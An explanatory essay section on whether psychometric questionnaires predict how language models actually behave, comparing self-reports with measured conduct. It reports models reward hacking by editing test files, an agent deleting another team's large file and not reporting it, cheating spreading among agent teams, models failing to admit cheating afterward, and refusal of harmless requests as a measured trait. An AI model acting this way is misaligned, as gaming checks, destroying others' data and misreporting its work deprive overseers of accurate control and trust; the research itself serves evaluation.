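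The format also affects the scores. All six responses are reasonable, so an officer who rarely chooses the Honesty-Humility response may simply prefer the conscientious one. The scene accounted for 38.9% of the variation in choices, and average differences between personas for only 3.8%. Choosing from a list is also still a statement about what one would do, so a model that chooses to report a colleague's misconduct in a story might not report it when it has access to the files and an email account.

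### A questionnaire written for models

All of these studies used traits that psychologists had found in people. Perhaps the questionnaires failed because models differ in other ways, or because so many items assume a body, friends or a past. Juan Manuel Contreras, an independent researcher, tested this in June 2026 in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He wrote 300 items about things that models do, such as adding disclaimers, refusing harmless requests and agreeing with users. He avoided references to feelings and used phrases such as "I tend to".

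The answers formed five stable factors. Responsiveness means adapting to the user and giving structured answers, and deference means staying within the request and withholding judgment. Guardedness is caution about ambiguous requests, boldness is originality and confidence, and verbosity covers preambles, disclaimers and unrequested offers of help.

To measure behavior, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user prompts and collected five replies to each from each of the 25 models. Three AI models rated all 2,500 replies on the five factors, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table gives the correlations across models.

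| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI ratings | Human and AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

Human and AI raters mostly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' self-descriptions were only weakly related to either group's ratings. Guardedness is the clearest example because the human ratings were most reliable for that trait. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

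Self-reports predicted behavior best for verbosity, though its confidence interval includes zero. Even these self-reports barely predicted how many words a model wrote (.12), and were slightly better at predicting how often it offered further help (.35).

Of the 300 items, 60 described a situation and offered four responses. These were also self-reports, but models' scores on them had almost no relationship with their scores on the ordinary items for the same behaviors (average correlation −.07).

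Contreras's result suggests that removing the 24 HEXACO items that have no referent for a model wouldn't be enough to make the questionnaire predict behavior reliably. The remaining items concern things a model can do, such as flattering, checking for mistakes or arguing when corrected. Contreras's items were all of this kind, yet models' answers to most of them didn't predict what the models did. The difficulty seems to lie at least partly in asking a model to describe itself.

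The table also shows a risk of using only AI raters to validate a questionnaire: a researcher who did so would have concluded that the responsiveness scale worked well. Self-reports on that scale correlated at .53 with the AI ratings but only .18 with the human ones. The difference was only just significant (*p* = .04), without a correction for the number of tests.

### Poor criteria and few models

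A defender of questionnaires can fairly reply that 20 prompts, four for each factor, are a small sample of behavior and may have given a cautious model few chances to be cautious. The reliability of the human ratings was only .31 to .62, so the highest correlations anyone could expect were between .55 and .78. Contreras also tried counting typical refusal phrases as an objective measure of guardedness, but discarded the count because it correlated at −.42 with the human ratings.

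The sample of models is also small. Contreras estimates that it would take about 50 models to reliably confirm a true correlation of .40. In people, Honesty-Humility predicts lying with a correlation of magnitude .27. If models' self-reports predicted their behavior equally well, a study of 25 models would find a significant result only about a quarter of the time. The models also aren't independent, because they came from 17 developers, and models from the same company share training data and methods.

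Averaging the five factors gives a more precise estimate, with a 95% confidence interval for the average correlation of −.07 to .18. Correcting for the unreliable human ratings raises the upper limit to about .27, the same as the human figure for lying. The study therefore makes it very unlikely that scores strongly predict what a model does, but it can't quite rule out the weak prediction found in people.

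Other questionnaires have so far failed to predict what models do, even when tested against better measures of behavior. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values. They compared the scores with how the models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighborhoods to Black and white users, and gave advice on dilemmas. Models with higher sexism scores also had higher racism scores, as theory predicts. But the sexism and racism scores correlated negatively with bias in the letters and recommendations, so choosing the model with the least prejudiced answers could have meant choosing a more biased one. With only 17 models, the exact correlations are uncertain, but the results don't support using the tests instead of checking the letters.

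### Measuring conduct directly

Researchers can also skip the questionnaire and measure what models do. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests, including one for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task or get a good score. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents worked through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

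The table combines rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with those that Faisal reports, for nine of the 20 models.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

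These differences are large enough to matter when choosing a model. Models with similar scores are harder to rank, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. A published questionnaire doesn't have this protection. The company sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

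A cheating rate can reflect traits other than honesty. The agent that deleted the file may have been careless, which is closer to low Conscientiousness. Rates also depend heavily on the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any record of teammates' work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

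Models could still have a lasting tendency to cheat despite such large swings. People also behave differently in different company, and a trait only requires that those who cheat more in one situation tend to cheat more in others. To test this, researchers would need to measure how often each model cheats in several kinds of situation. A model's cheating rate when it works alone may be a poor guide to how it behaves in a team.

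### Cheating rates and Honesty-Humility scores

No published study seems to have correlated models' Honesty-Humility scores with their measured rates of cheating. Liu and colleagues compared answers to Honesty-Humility items with choices in written scenes, but those choices are closer to answers on a situational judgment test than to measured cheating.

The closest evidence comes from *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which compared what five models said about taking shortcuts with what they did. Each model responded to 200 dilemmas about shortcuts, then made 120 attempts at impossible coding tasks under three levels of pressure. A model could cheat by editing the test file or by writing code to satisfy a faulty test. Across the 15 combinations of model and pressure, the correlation between stated willingness to take shortcuts and cheating was .30, which wasn't statistically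 significant (*p* = .27).

The paper concludes that what the models said didn't predict what they did. But a correlation of .30 is about as strong as the link between Honesty-Humility and lying in people, and five models are too few to distinguish a link of that size from none.

Asking a model about its conduct afterward doesn't work well either. After models attempted to cheat in tests, the UK's AI Security Institute asked them whether they had done anything prohibited. They didn't consistently admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates from 475 runs per model, including 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

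A direct test of Honesty-Humility would be easy to run but hard to interpret. Gray Swan publishes its rates, the questionnaire is free for nonprofit research, and all 20 models could complete the 100-item form in a few hours. But with 20 models, a correlation has to reach about .44 to be statistically significant, and reliably detecting one of .27 would take about 105 models. Many models also score close to the maximum on Honesty-Humility, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. If one model cheats in 1% of runs and another in 60%, but both score 4.8, their scores give no basis for choosing between them.
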